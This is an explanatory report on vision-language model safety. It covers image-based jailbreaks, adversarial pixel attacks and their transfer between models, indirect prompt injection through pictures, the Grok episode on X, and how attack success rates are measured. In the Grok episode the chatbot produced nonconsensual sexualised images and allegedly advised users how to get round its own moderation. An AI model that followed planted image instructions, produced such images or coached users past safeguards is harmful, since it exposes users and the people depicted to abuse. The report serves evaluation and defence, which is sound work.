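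Röttger and colleagues also counted answers that were "safe by accident", meaning harmless only because the model had missed the danger. These made up 53% of Qwen2-VL-7B's answers. A more capable version might understand more of the prompts and then give more harmful answers. GPT-4o's share of accidentally safe answers fell from 5.5% with images to 0.5% with text, so it too understood the written versions better.

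GPT-4o failed 1% of the time on this suite and 78.6% of the time on VLSBench. Much of that gap comes from the scoring. Röttger and colleagues counted an answer as unsafe only if it encouraged or helped with the harmful act, whereas Hu and colleagues required a refusal or a warning. Some of the dangers in VLSBench are also slight. For example, one answer marked unsafe suggested a game in which children play prison inmates. The VLSBench figure mostly shows how often GPT-4o failed to point out a risk and is not a rate of serious harm.

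Newer models still make some of these errors. Noe, Suzuki and colleagues (2026), in *Multimodal Safety Evaluation of Vision-Language Models in Japanese*, translated most of the suite and had people rate the answers to 80 prompts per model. With images, 3.2% of GPT-5's answers and 6.2% of Gemini 3 Flash's were unsafe, only a handful each. Images raised the unsafe share slightly for both, though the increase was statistically significant only for Gemini. In the open models, images mainly made the answers less useful. Across all five models, people found 38 answers in which the model had clearly misread the image, and nine of these were unsafe.

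A model could fail on such prompts because it doesn't detect the danger or because it doesn't connect the danger with the request. Dehghan Tarzjani and colleagues separated the two causes with 60 pairs of nearly identical images, such as a pair that differs only in the colour of a traffic light. The three open models they tested judged an unsafe image to be safe 78 times. In 61 of those cases, the models correctly answered a question about the decisive detail, which suggests that they had detected it but not connected it with the request.

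The researchers then copied internal vectors from the safe version of an input into the unsafe version to find where the verdict changed. The decisive information is first at the image positions, then at the words after the image, and finally at the last position. In the cases the models got wrong, this information had not passed from the image to the words. Strengthening that transfer corrected 32 of 59 such errors, which is good evidence that weak transfer was a cause. However, the models gave only yes-or-no verdicts on safety and may behave differently in ordinary conversation.

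Images are only part of the problem, because models seem to find it hard to combine two harmless-looking facts even when both are in words. When Dehghan Tarzjani and colleagues replaced images with written captions in a related test, the three models judged 42, 38 and 24 of 57 pairs correctly, compared with 43, 39 and 28 with the images. Hu and colleagues tried captions on two models and saw a small improvement in one and a decline in the other. Photos make the difficulty more common, because people who upload a photo tend to write "this" instead of naming what it shows.

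### Small changes to pixels

A model can respond differently to two images that look identical to a person. Each pixel enters the model as a number, and anyone who has the model's weights (the numbers it learned in training) can calculate which slight changes would push its internal vectors towards a chosen result. Typed text leaves less room for this because an attacker can't change a word by a tiny amount. A filter that searches for harmful pictures may detect only an ordinary scene in the altered image.

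OpenAI and Anthropic keep the weights of their leading models secret, so an attacker has to develop the image on an open model and hope that it also works on the closed one. For some time this mostly failed. *Understanding Adversarial Transfer* (2025) describes earlier experiments in which such images had little or no effect on other models, even when researchers had tuned the images against eight models at once. Text jailbreaks did transfer between models of the same family. A plausible reason is that the models share a language, but each builds its own internal vectors. This would also explain why images tuned to fool MiniGPT-4 had so little effect on GPT-4V.

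Recent image attacks transfer better from one model to another. Cui, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Toward Universal and Transferable Jailbreak Attacks on Vision-Language Models*, attribute earlier failures to images that fit a single model too closely, and report strong transfer with a method that avoids this. *One Attack to Fool Them All* (2026) describes highly transferable attacks on frontier models. Keeping a model's weights secret still makes these attacks harder, but developers can no longer rely on it to stop them, and open models never had that protection.

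### Instructions in somebody else's picture

In all of these cases the attacker is the user. But when a model acts for a user, for example by reading web pages or answering email, someone else can also give it instructions. A picture on a web page may contain written instructions for the model to do something the user never asked for. Security researchers call this indirect prompt injection. Because the model reads images and words as one sequence, it can't reliably distinguish the user's instructions from text in a picture.

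Refusal training offers little protection against an instruction planted in an image, since the instruction may be harmless in itself. Forwarding a document, for example, is a normal task that does damage only if the wrong person asked for it. A test that counts refusals of harmful requests would miss this, so testers have to check whether the model's actions changed after it received the image. Limits on what the model may do without the user's approval help even when it tries to follow the planted instruction.

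An outsider might also just want to make the assistant useless. Zhang, Feng and colleagues mention an attacker who can attach an image to another user's request. A blank image makes some models stricter, so attaching one could be enough to block some harmless work, and the image would contain nothing for a filter to find.

### Do newer models still do worse with images?

*Same Model, Different Weakness* (Ford, Van Doren and colleagues, 2026) compared text-only and image versions of 363 attack scenarios and found that images did not make attacks more successful overall. The researchers tested both versions in English and Mexican Spanish on Claude Sonnet 4.5, GPT-5, Pixtral Large and Qwen Omni, and native speakers rated the answers. The attacks succeeded 26.0% of the time as text and 24.4% with images. For GPT-5 in English, the rates were 17.7% as text and 18.6% with images.

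The same scenarios had also worked slightly better as text on the previous generation of models, so this does not show that newer models have closed a gap. The scenarios also share a weakness that Hu and colleagues found in older tests. In 211 of the 363 image versions, the harmful request stayed in the typed text beside a harmless picture. Only 63 versions paired a harmful picture with a harmless or ambiguous caption. Those became more effective in Spanish, while verbal tactics such as role-play became less effective. Like Derner and Batistič's results, this suggests that developers should test images and languages together, because a model that passes in English may fail in another language.

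Safeguards in open models can still be much weaker for images than for text. *MMAligner* (2026) reports that the refusal rate of four such models fell by an average of 31.61% when equivalent unsafe requests included an image. With images, two of the models, LLaVA and LLaVA-NeXT, refused less than 5% of the time.

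## What misuse has been recorded since image-capable models were released?

The best-documented case of misuse took little skill or patience, unlike many of the attacks that researchers have tried on these models. Around New Year 2026, users of the social network X asked its built-in chatbot, Grok, to undress people in ordinary photos, and Grok posted the results in public. At the time, Elon Musk's AI company xAI owned X and made Grok. *States sue Musk companies over flood of sexualized images* (Rankin, 2026), an Associated Press article, reports that xAI now belongs to Musk's SpaceX and is called SpaceX Super Intelligence.

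### What xAI had published beforehand

On 17 November 2025, about six weeks before the episode, xAI released the *Grok 4.1 Model Card* (2025), a short report on its latest chat model. According to the report, xAI sent the model several thousand disallowed requests in six languages. The version that reasons before it answers complied with 7% of them, and the version that answers directly complied with 5%. When xAI added jailbreaks, the rates fell to 2% or less. Jailbreaks don't normally make a model safer, so xAI probably tried them only on requests the model would otherwise have refused, which leaves out the ones it already answered.

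None of the tests reported in the card involved editing a photo, so readers could not have learned from it how Grok would respond to a request to undress someone. The card covers a chat model, so xAI may have tested image editing separately. xAI listed child sexual abuse material among the subjects its input filters block, but it published error rates only for the biology and chemistry filter. That filter missed at most 3% of direct requests and 12% to 20% of requests with an added prompt injection.

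xAI's refusal policy would not obviously have stopped such requests either. The company trained the model to refuse when a request shows a clear intent to break the law, and to avoid refusing requests that are merely sensitive. Putting a stranger in a bikini is degrading, but whether it is illegal depends on the country and the picture.

On 30 December, xAI updated its framework for severe risks, which is organised around malicious use and loss of control (xAI, 2025). The malicious uses it covers in detail involve weapons of mass destruction and cyberattacks. One condition for releasing a model is that it answers fewer than one in 20 restricted questions about biology and chemistry. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* found a similar emphasis in other developers' frameworks.

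xAI also presented Grok's presence on X as a safety advantage. Most people use chatbots in private, so outsiders rarely see new forms of abuse, whereas anyone can see what Grok posts on X. xAI wrote that it monitors these public exchanges and responds rapidly to risks of the kind the framework covers. The surge in undressing requests began the next day, and X took eight days to restrict the feature. xAI may not have had sexual images in mind when it wrote that passage. The delay still suggests that a developer can have a problem in full view and be slow to act on it.

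### From the launch to the January restrictions

X introduced the feature for altering real photos on 29 December, according to Newswav's *Grok flooded X with over 3 million sexualized images*. A user could reply to another person's photo, tag the @grok account and ask for a change without the consent of the person in the photo.

Interest rose sharply on 31 December, after Musk shared a Grok picture of himself in a bikini. Using data from a company that collects posts on X, Conger, Freedman and Thompson (2026) counted Grok's images for the New York Times in *Elon Musk’s Grok A.I. Chatbot Made Millions of Sexualized Images*. They found more than 4.4 million between 31 December and 8 January, about 14 times as many as in the previous nine days.

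Many of the requests for these pictures were sexual, though not all of the pictures were. The Guardian reported on roughly 500 posts collected by a doctoral researcher at Trinity College Dublin. Nearly three-quarters asked for nonconsensual images of real women or minors with clothing removed or added. Some users made these requests in replies to women's selfies. Indicator's *Grok brings nonconsensual image abuse to the masses* describes crueller edits, including one that put a Holocaust survivor in a swastika bikini. AI Forensics' *Grok Generating Flood of Sexualized Images of Women and Minors* (2026) also found illegal Nazi and ISIS material among Grok's images.

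X at first put the responsibility on users. At the start of January, its Safety account warned that people who prompted Grok to make illegal content would face consequences, as Indonesia Tribune's *Ofcom Investigates Elon Musk's X Over Grok AI Sexual Deepfakes* (2026) reports. Two restrictions followed:

- On 8 January, X limited image creation through Grok to users who pay for certain premium features. (Newswav gives the date as 9 January.)
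- On 14 January, X announced that it had stopped the @grok account from editing images of real people to show them in revealing clothing.

The first restriction greatly reduced the number of images, according to Conger and colleagues. It did not stop paying users, and Virginia later argued in a lawsuit that it "simply made that generation profitable". After the second restriction, Grok largely ignored requests to show people in bikinis but still showed them in leotards and one-piece swimsuits. X seems to have blocked certain garments more effectively than the sexualising of strangers' photos. The new limits did not apply to Grok's separate app and website, where users could continue in private.

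### How many images were there?

The most quoted estimate comes from the Center for Countering Digital Hate (CCDH), a group that campaigns against online abuse. CCDH drew a random sample of 20,000 images from the 4.6 million that Grok had posted publicly on X between 29 December and 8 January, and used AI to help classify them. The Decoder's *Elon Musk's AI chatbot Grok flooded X with millions of sexualized images* reproduces the results. CCDH judged 12,995 of the sampled images to be sexualised, including 101 that appeared to show children. Scaled up to all 4.6 million images, these counts give an estimated 3,002,712 sexualised images, including 23,338 that appeared to show children.

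Those totals are far less exact than they look. A standard calculation from the sample counts shows that chance alone could shift the three million by about 30,000 in either direction, a negligible amount. The estimate for children is based on only 101 pictures, so the same calculation gives a range of roughly 19,000 to 28,000.

Classification errors could matter more than chance, particularly in the count of children, because CCDH had to judge age from appearance. If the process wrongly flagged one in a thousand of the sampled images as showing a sexualised child, and nobody corrected the mistakes, about 20 of the 101 would be errors. The process could also have missed some children who looked older.

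The total also depends on the definition of "sexualised". CCDH included images of people in sexual positions, in underwear or swimwear, or covered in fluid meant to look sexual, so Musk's bikini picture would have counted. An image alone doesn't show whether the person in it agreed to the edit, or whether the original was already a swimsuit photo. The three million is therefore an estimate of sexualised images, and the number made without consent is unknown.

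Two other analyses used different methods and also found that such images made up a large share of Grok's output.

| Analysis | Images examined | What it counted | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| CCDH, as given by The Decoder | Random sample of 20,000 | Sexualised images of men, women or children | 65% |
| Conger and colleagues | 525,000 posted from 1 to 7 January | Sexualised images of women | At least 41% |
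| AI Forensics | More than 20,000 | People in minimal attire | 53% |

Conger and colleagues used one AI model to find images containing women and another to judge whether they were sexual, then checked a selection by hand. Their deliberately cautious estimate was 1.8 million sexualised images of women. CCDH's estimate was three million, partly because the two counts did not cover the same people and presumably also because they defined "sexualised" differently. By either estimate, Grok produced sexualised images on an enormous scale.

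Estimates of the share of images showing children also depend on what is counted. AI Forensics used Google's Gemini model to estimate ages and found that 2% of all images showed someone who looked 18 or younger. That is four times CCDH's 0.5%, but it includes people who looked 18 and images that were not sexual.

The AI detection company Copyleaks gave a much lower figure than CCDH, but it based that figure only on the images it observed and was not estimating the total. According to Indicator, Copyleaks found about one nonconsensual sexualised image per minute on 31 December, a figure it called conservative. CCDH's total works out at 190 sexualised images per minute.

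Some later accounts differ from what CCDH reported. Vergnolle (2026), in *Grok is a Make-or-Break Test for the EU’s Digital Services Act*, writes that users generated at least 23,000 images of child sexual abuse. CCDH's figure was a central estimate, not a minimum, and its definition included swimwear, so some of the images might not meet a legal definition of abuse material. The Record's *State AGs sue SpaceX for Grok chatbot’s generation of non-consensual sexual images* (2026) gives the period as eight days, but the rate of 190 images per minute fits only CCDH's original period of 11 days.

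For comparison, Conger and colleagues cite research on Mr. Deepfakes, one of the largest forums for fake sexual images of real people. At its peak in 2023, it hosted 43,000 videos of 3,800 people. A video takes more work to make than a picture, so the forum's total isn't equivalent to Grok's. Grok's pictures also appeared in replies on a major social network, so they reached people who had never looked for such a forum.

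### What happened after the restrictions?

Some edited images stayed online after new edits were blocked. Oregon's justice department said that nearly 30% of the sexualised images of children in CCDH's sample were still publicly accessible a week or more after CCDH identified them (Silverman, 2026, *Elon Musk’s SpaceX sued over allegations Grok made child sex abuse images*, Newsweek). That is about 30 images, too few for a precise removal rate but enough to show that X had not found them all. According to The Record, many images remained available at separate web addresses after X had removed the posts.

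In June 2026, the magazine WIRED found explicit deepfakes of prominent women still on Grok's platform. IBTimes UK's *Grok Continues Hosting Sexualised Deepfakes of Famous Women Months After xAI Pledge* (2026) reports that xAI removed the material behind the links WIRED had found. WIRED's finding shows poor moderation months after the company had promised to do better. It is weaker evidence about whether the January restrictions worked, because images online in June may predate them and because they covered only the @grok account.

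Oregon and Virginia went further in November, alleging that Grok could still produce sexual images of people without their consent and that it "even advises users how to circumvent its own limited moderation measures". If it does give such advice, the model has failed as well as the filters around it. No court has tested either claim yet.

### Regulators and state attorneys general

Within days, Malaysia and Indonesia announced temporary bans on Grok, and several other countries opened investigations. Britain's communications regulator, Ofcom, began one in January that could lead to a fine of £18 million or 10% of X's worldwide revenue, whichever is greater. Ofcom (2026) was still publishing updates on the investigation in October.

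The European inquiries bear most directly on what the company did before release. The European Commission opened an investigation under the Digital Services Act, which requires very large platforms to assess and reduce the risks of their services. According to Privacy International's *Collateral Damage*, the Commission argued that X may have failed to assess the risks properly before it launched Grok's image features in Europe. Ireland's data protection regulator is examining several possible breaches of privacy law, including a possible failure by X to carry out a required assessment of the effects on people's data. Britain's privacy regulator also opened an investigation. These inquiries could establish whether X examined the risk at all, which outsiders can't tell from a missing test result.

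According to Vergnolle, the Commission had not announced a decision by early December 2026. Vergnolle sees the case as a test of whether Europe will enforce its existing rules. A new EU ban on AI tools for undressing people in images took effect the same week.

In the United States, California's attorney general opened an investigation on 14 January, according to Common Sense Media (2026). Attorneys general from 35 states, territories and the District of Columbia also wrote to xAI that month. According to the D.C. Attorney General's office, in *Attorney General Schwalb Demands That X Stop Flood of Nonconsensual, Sexually Explicit*, they asked the company to remove the images and act against the users who had made illegal ones. They also asked it to let all X users decide whether Grok may edit their content. This would protect people without relying on a filter to recognise a harmful edit.

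The tone was fairly cooperative at first. The Pennsylvania Attorney General's office welcomed xAI's willingness to meet and hoped for lasting changes. But the City of Baltimore (2026) filed a consumer protection suit on 24 March, and Oregon and Virginia, which had signed the January letter, filed their own on 23 November.

Both states sued under consumer protection law, so their cases concern what the companies told the public as well as what Grok produced. The states cite X's "zero tolerance" policy on child sexual exploitation and its January statements about new safeguards, which they call misleading. Virginia is seeking $2,500 for each wilful violation, and both states want the companies to give up any profits from the alleged violations.

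### Did testing miss this?

The 5% and 7% failure rates in xAI's model card apply to harmful requests to a chat model, not to photo editing. Nothing that happened on X contradicts them, and there is little sign that xAI measured them wrongly.

A failure to test is more plausible. Oregon alleges that Grok lacked adequate red teaming before release, proper filters and independent evaluation. This is a plaintiff's claim, and the word "adequate" means it does not rule out some testing.

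X's own documents provide firmer evidence of a gap in its risk assessment. Vergnolle found that none of X's three annual risk reports under the Digital Services Act mentioned Grok as a risk, although X had built the chatbot into its service. In one report, X rated the spread of child sexual abuse material as a "low risk item" because it considered its controls sufficient. Vergnolle argues that X had to include Grok because it was either part of X or closely enough related to it. The Commission may disagree on that legal point, but either way regulators cannot learn how people might misuse the image generator from a risk report that leaves it out.

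The remaining possibility is that the company knew and went ahead. Several facts and allegations point that way:

- xAI offered a "Spicy" mode that turned AI-generated images into sexualised video clips. In their January letter, the attorneys general had already described such behaviour as "a feature, not a bug", according to Kelley Drye's *35 State AGs Don’t Grok xAI, Issue Letter of Concern*.
- Virginia alleges that xAI's published instructions told Grok to "assume good intent" and stated that words such as "teenage" or "girl" did not necessarily mean that a person was underage.
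- Grok's safety team reportedly had two or three members for most of 2025, a figure that Vergnolle takes from press reports on internal documents.
- Oregon alleges that the companies knew about potentially exploitative content before the public controversy.

It seems more likely to me that the developer chose to allow edits that put adults in bikinis than that it missed a problem only better red teamers could have caught.

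Users got these images by asking for them in plain words, so a tester who typed the same request would probably have seen the same result. Either no tester tried it, or one did and the company accepted the outcome. The company's internal records would show which happened, and the lawsuits may make some of those records public.

The sexualised images of children are less likely to have been a deliberate choice by xAI, because its policies prohibited them and it listed such material among the subjects its filters block. It is more likely that the filter was weak or that nobody had tested it on edited photos.

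The company rejects the states' account. In a statement to Newsweek, it called sexual content involving minors abhorrent and said the people responsible were "deliberately violating our Terms of Service and working aggressively to circumvent our safeguards". It said that it had promptly tightened its protections, that classifiers check every prompt and output, and that it takes action against accounts and notifies law enforcement.

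Some users did work around safeguards. But the reply doesn't fit the simplest requests well, because X did not announce a block on revealing edits by @grok until 14 January. The company also described its classifiers in the present tense, without saying which were running on 31 December.

### How much misuse needed a jailbreak?

CCDH and the New York Times classified pictures, not prompts, so we can't tell from their figures how many users had to get around a safeguard. The other evidence is mixed. Many of the requests in the Trinity College sample were for ordinary changes of clothing, but users in the sample also coached one another on how to word requests. Virginia alleges that people openly traded jailbreak prompts and that the companies were slow to respond. Indicator mentions that people exchanged similar tips on Telegram. It is likely that most of the swimwear edits needed no jailbreak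 and that users who wanted explicit nudity needed one more often.

Whether misuse counts as a jailbreak also depends on the product's rules. Before 14 January, a user who asked @grok to show someone in a photo wearing a bikini was using a function that X offered openly. After that date, a user who got a similar picture by asking for a leotard was working around a restriction, although the harm to the person in the photo was much the same. A product with no safeguards would have no jailbreaks, so a low share of jailbreaks in recorded misuse is not evidence that a product is safe.

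In a 2024 study, Marchal and colleagues at Google DeepMind found that most misuse needed no attack on a model, which supports the same conclusion. But they counted cases, so the whole Grok episode might add only one, the same as a single doctored photo of a politician. A share of cases therefore doesn't measure the share of victims or of harmful images.

### What the record leaves out

The Grok figures cover only images that the chatbot posted publicly on X. They omit images made in the app or on the website. According to Indicator, the Internet Watch Foundation, a British charity that works against child abuse imagery, found that users had generated sexual images of children aged 11 to 13 there. Private images may cause less public humiliation, but researchers can't sample them, and victims may never learn of them.

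Smaller tools get even less attention. Silverman describes a case at a Pennsylvania high school in which a boy allegedly used an app called Movely to make sexualised videos of five girls. One victim learned of them when friends approached her at school. The case came to light because people at the school talked about it and a parent later spoke to a reporter. A sample of posts on X would not reveal it, and the tests that large developers publish don't cover apps like Movely.

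Researchers also depend on access that a platform can refuse. Marsh writes in *Sexualized images on X* that X blocked AlgorithmWatch's research into AI-generated sexual images, a problem that goes well beyond Grok. Musk sued CCDH in 2023 for collecting data from X to study hate speech. A court dismissed the suit, and an appeal was pending in January 2026. Such disputes may discourage other groups from collecting the data.

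There are also fewer independent sources than there appear to be. Both state lawsuits draw heavily on press investigations, as Rankin notes, and both cite CCDH's estimate. A news story that takes the estimate from a lawsuit adds no new evidence. The New York Times count is valuable because its reporters analysed the images themselves.

Companies' reports about their own products are an uncertain measure of misuse. According to Oregon, xAI and X together sent 116,850 reports of suspected child exploitation to the US national clearing house in December 2025 and 220,234 in January 2026. The state treats the increase as evidence of poor safeguards. It could also mean that the companies were looking harder, and the totals include reports about X that may be unrelated to Grok. Oregon also says investigators could initially act on fewer than 13,500 of the more than 135,000 reports xAI has submitted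 since the start of 2025, because the rest lacked necessary information.

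## When can test results be compared with later attacks?

The percentages in xAI's model card can't be compared with those in the studies of Grok's images, because neither set measures the share of misuse attempts that succeeded. Two figures can be just as hard to compare even when both are called attack success rates.

### What an attack success rate estimates

Chouldechova and colleagues use a medical trial to explain the problem. If researchers compared two-year survival on a new drug with three-year survival on the old one, nobody would accept the result, and adding more patients wouldn't help, because the two percentages estimate different things.

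An attack success rate is also an estimate. Testers try a limited number of attacks in order to learn about a much larger population of attacks. The threat model defines that population, including how common each goal is. For one attempt per goal, the quantity of interest is

α = P(s(R, G) = 1)

Here G is a goal drawn at random from the attackers' goals, R is the model's answer under the stated conditions, and s equals 1 if the answer is actually harmful. A test can only approximate this, using a set of prompts in place of the attackers' goals and a judge's verdict in place of s. If testers make several attempts per goal, they also need an aggregation rule to combine the results into one for that goal.

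Chouldechova and colleagues argue that two rates can be compared if the quantities behind them are comparable and each test measures its own quantity accurately. They call these conditions conceptual coherence and measurement validity. *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove* (2026) points out that the argument does not quantify how far off a given rate may be. The argument also applies only to rates, not to single attacks that show a fault exists.

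### How the rate can change while the model stays the same

An attack's measured success rate can depend more on how success is defined than on the attack itself. *Concerns in Benchmarking Jailbreaks* (Nguyen, Menon and colleagues, 2026) tested eight attacks on three small open models, using 50 harmful requests. One attack translated the requests into languages such as Zulu and Scots Gaelic. When success meant only that the answer contained no standard refusal phrase, this attack succeeded 96.0% of the time and ranked first. When success also required a judge model to rate the answer as specific and convincing, the same attack succeeded 2.7% of the time and ranked last. The researchers read 50 answers from one model and found that 31 only translated the request back into English.

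Judges also make mistakes when everyone agrees on the definition. *An Empirical Measurement of Jailbreaking Evaluators* (2026) found that six judging methods differed substantially in how well they agreed with people, even when they used the same underlying model. The expected result of a test with one attempt per goal is

measured rate = (share of harmful answers caught × α) + (share of harmless answers wrongly flagged × (1 − α))

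Suppose 1% of answers are harmful, and the judge flags 90% of those but also 5% of harmless ones. The measured rate is then about 5.9%, and most of the answers counted as successful attacks are harmless.

The choice of goals has a similar effect. Chouldechova and colleagues examined 160 supposedly harmful prompts from an earlier jailbreak study, one of which asked for tips on using adult dating apps. Of the ten prompts about political activities, they found that seven were borderline under OpenAI's policy, answering one would clearly break it, and answering the other two clearly would not, so a model can fail such a test by giving answers that the policy allows.

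Even well-chosen test prompts may not match what attackers want. Suppose a model fails on 1% of attempts to obtain private data and 9% of attempts to obtain sexual images. A test with equal numbers of each would give a failure rate of 5%. If nine in ten attempts after release sought sexual images and the rest sought private data, the rate would be 8.2%, although the model is the same.

Test results also depend on the setting. VentureBeat reports that in tests of Claude Opus 4.6, a prompt injection attack failed in all 200 attempts in a restricted coding environment. In a system with a graphical interface, it succeeded on 17.8% of single attempts when safeguards were off. For the later Opus 4.8, again in a coding environment, VentureBeat reports a success rate of 7.03% per attempt, which safeguards cut to 2.09%. The attacks and the environments may have differed between the two coding tests,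 so the higher rate for Opus 4.8 does not necessarily mean that the newer model was worse.

Tests also differ in how they combine the results of repeated attempts. Usually an attack counts as successful if any attempt succeeds. *The Great Pretender* (2026) also considers a rule that requires every attempt to succeed, so the success rate falls as the number of attempts rises. Nguyen and colleagues showed that changing the number of attempts allowed can reverse the ranking of two attacks. On one model, an attack that repeatedly rewrites the request had a success rate of 64%, compared with 32% for an attack based on nested fictional scenes. When the researchers cut the rewriting attack from five parallel searches to one and gave the fictional attack five attempts instead of one, the rewriting attack's rate fell to 16% and the fictional attack's rose to 66%.

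### One try and a hundred tries

Suppose each try of an attack has a 1% chance of success, whatever the goal, and the tries are independent. A developer who tries each goal once will measure a success rate of about 1%. An attacker who tries one goal 100 times will succeed at least once with a probability of 1 − 0.99¹⁰⁰, or about 63%. A test result of 1% and a later report of 63% can therefore come from the same model.

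Chouldechova and colleagues found a comparison of this kind in an earlier published study of a new attack, which varies the settings that control how a model picks its words. The study reported that the new attack reached 89% of its goals on Meta's open model Llama 2, compared with 31% for an established attack. But the new attack generated 392 answers per goal and chose the most promising, while the established attack generated only one.

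To see how much the settings themselves mattered, researchers collected 49 answers to each of 100 harmful prompts at each of 49 settings. On the larger of the two chat models they tested, about 20% of single answers were harmful at nearly every setting, but the share of prompts with at least one harmful answer rose as the settings became more random. More randomness made some prompts less likely to produce a harmful answer, but it gave many others a small chance instead of almost none, which made at least one harmful answer in 49 tries more likely for those prompts.

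They also sent the 160 prompts from the earlier jailbreak study to the smaller chat model 50 times each, with no jailbreak and with the model set to give very random answers. At least one answer counted as harmful for 83% of the prompts. The best of 17 jailbreaks in that study had reached 88%, although with a different judge. Many of the prompts are mild, so the 83% is a poor measure of danger, but it suggests that much of the jailbreaks' apparent success could have come from repetition.

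Nguyen and colleagues found the same effect at a more ordinary setting, the default in a common program for running open models. When they sent Llama 2 their 50 requests once each, without an attack, none of their three judges counted any successes. After 100 tries per request, the judge model counted 50% of the requests as successes, and an informal reading by hand put the share at about 42%.

More tries also give the judge more chances to make a mistake. If a model never gives a harmful answer, but the judge wrongly flags 1% of harmless answers at random, the model would appear to fail on 63% of goals after 100 tries per goal.

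The formula assumes that every goal is equally easy, which is seldom true. An average elicitation probability of 1% can lead to very different results after 100 independent tries:

| How the 1% is spread across goals | Goals reached within 100 tries |
|---|---|
| Every goal has a 1% chance per try | 63% |
| A fifth of the goals have a 5% chance, the rest none | 20% |
| One goal in 100 always works, the rest never do | 1% |

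If a request succeeds 1% of the time on a single try, an attacker who only repeats it 100 times could have anywhere from a 1% to a 63% chance of success. Measured rates also tend to be lower than they would be if every attempt had the same independent chance of success. According to The Decoder's *Claude Opus 4.5 resists prompt injections better than rivals*, strong prompt injections succeeded against that model 4.7% of the time with one attempt, 33.6% with ten and 63% with 100. If the attempts were independent, the rates would be 38% for ten and 99% for 100. Some of the attacks probably had almost no chance of working, however often the testers repeated them.

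An adaptive attacker can exceed the formula's limit, because the chance of success may rise as the attacker learns from failures. *EvalSafetyGap* (2026) therefore advises against combining single-attempt, repeated-attempt and multi-turn results into one curve unless the tests used the same attacks, judges and sampling rules. Developers who want their figures to be useful later should publish the success rate for several different numbers of attempts.

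### The same prompts on two generations of models

The data company Appen has run the closest thing to a controlled comparison over time. For *Red Teaming Multimodal Language Models*, Van Doren and Ford (2025) had 26 red teamers write 726 prompts in pairs. Both prompts in a pair used the same attack strategy, but one included an image and the other was text only. They sent the prompts to four models, and 17 people rated the answers from 1 (not at all harmful) to 5 (extremely harmful) without knowing which model had written them. In 2026 the team sent the same prompts to the four successor models, which brought the total to 82,256 ratings.

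| Older and newer model | Text only | With image | All prompts | All prompts, at least moderately harmful |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o, GPT-5 | 30%, 26% | 9%, 27% | 19%, 27% | 15%, 13% |
| Claude Sonnet 3.5, 4.5 | 12%, 20% | 5%, 19% | 11%, 19% | 6%, 8% |
| Pixtral 12B, Large | 63%, 60% | 61%, 50% | 62%, 55% | 53%, 43% |
| Qwen VL Plus, Omni | 31%, 33% | 47%, 35% | 39%, 34% | 31%, 27% |

The team reported the first two columns of rates, and the last two are calculated from its counts of ratings. The team gives conflicting figures elsewhere for some of the older models, so the split between text and images is less certain than the totals.

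By the team's measure, the GPT and Claude models became easier to attack, while the Pixtral and Qwen models became harder to attack. GPT's increase in vulnerability came entirely from prompts with images. Claude became more vulnerable to both image and text prompts, and Pixtral became less vulnerable to both. Qwen became less vulnerable to prompts with images but slightly more vulnerable to text prompts.

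The GPT result depends on how harmful an answer must be to count. The team's measure includes answers that raters considered only "mildly harmful", a category the rating scale describes as minor and negligible. If only answers rated at least moderately harmful count, GPT-5 did slightly better than GPT-4o. The other three model families changed in the same direction under both definitions.

The raters also changed. Twelve people rated the newer models, and they were apparently all new, since the analysis counts 29 raters. Raters disagreed most often about whether an answer was harmless or mildly harmful, and the team's measure depends on that distinction. A stricter second group could have made GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 look worse than they were, but it would not easily explain why Pixtral and Qwen improved. In the team's English and Spanish study, GPT-5 had rates of about 18% on the same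 English scenarios, rather than 27%, so the rate can vary considerably even when the prompts and the model name are the same.

Refusals also make these results harder to compare. Raters marked 63% of their ratings of GPT-4o as stock refusals, meaning that the model didn't engage at all, but only 0.4% of those of GPT-5. Among the remaining ratings, 52% were harmful for GPT-4o and 27% for GPT-5. GPT-5 engaged with far more of the prompts, usually without harm, although some of its longer refusals may have counted as engagement. The 52% may also make GPT-4o look worse than it was, because the prompts it didn't refuse were probably the ones whose harm was hardest to see.

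The team attributes Claude's low rates to frequent refusals, but its own counts don't support this. Stock refusals made up 13% of the ratings for Claude Sonnet 3.5 and about 1% for its successor, far less than for GPT-4o. Van Doren and Ford sensibly recommend reporting refusals separately from the harmfulness of the other answers.

### What a fixed set of prompts misses

Repeating the same prompts shows whether old attacks still work, but not how hard it is to find a new one, which matters more to an attacker whose first attempt has failed. The Appen prompts were also limited to single messages in US English about illegal activity, disinformation and unethical behaviour.

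Developers can train their models on attacks that have become public, so a lower attack success rate on a fixed set may overstate the improvement. *MLCommons Jailbreak Benchmark v1.0* (Maple, Yucel and colleagues, 2026) keeps its attack prompts secret partly for this reason. Such training is unlikely to explain a higher rate, because it is meant to make the attacks fail.

Models can also learn to recognise what jailbreaks look like. Maple and colleagues sent eight open models the same harmful requests with and without known text jailbreaks. The average share of unsafe answers rose from 11.08% to 18.65% with the jailbreaks, but three of the larger models gave fewer unsafe answers, possibly because they refused anything that resembled a jailbreak. That would help against a copied attack but not against one in an unfamiliar form.

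Testers can partly correct for this by giving equally skilled red teamers the same number of hours and tries against the old and new versions, and letting them adapt to each instead of reusing fixed prompts. The results would vary more between teams, so it makes sense to run the fixed prompts as well.

### What a fair comparison needs

A comparison between a test and later attacks has to keep several things the same, and outsiders can obtain only some of them.

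| What the comparison needs | What outsiders can obtain |
|---|---|
| The same model version | Available for open models, because anyone can keep a copy. For closed models, only while the developer still offers that version |
| The same safeguards | Rarely available. Outsiders can test today's product but can't restore the filters it had at release |
| The same definition of harm | Often only broad categories, without the full grading rules |
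| The same judge | They can use their own judge on both sets of answers if they have the answers. They seldom have the developer's judge |
| The same number of tries | Available only if the developer publishes it |
| A count of attempts after release, including failures | Almost never available for private conversations |

The last item is the hardest to replace. Journalists and researchers mostly see attacks that worked, and they can't calculate the success rate without the failures. Grok was a partial exception, because researchers with enough access to X could have counted the public requests as well as the images.

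A developer could make this comparison from its own records. It would group the logged attempts by user and goal, and note which try, if any, produced the first harmful answer. It could then report the share of goals reached within one, ten and 100 tries beside the test results for the same numbers of tries. It should also compare each type of harm separately, since real attackers' goals differ from those in the test. The count would still be incomplete, because the developer won't recognize every disguised request in the logs and some people use several accounts.

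The developer should also replay successful real-world attacks on the version it originally released, with the safeguards in place at release. If an attack works on that version, the weakness existed at release, and the developer can check whether the tests covered it. If the attack works only on a later version, an update probably introduced the problem.

Comparing test results with later attacks depends on keeping the model's original answers, so that a new judge can grade the old test and the later attacks by the same rules. Chouldechova and colleagues warn that researchers often can't correct a faulty comparison afterwards unless somebody logged the experiment in great detail.

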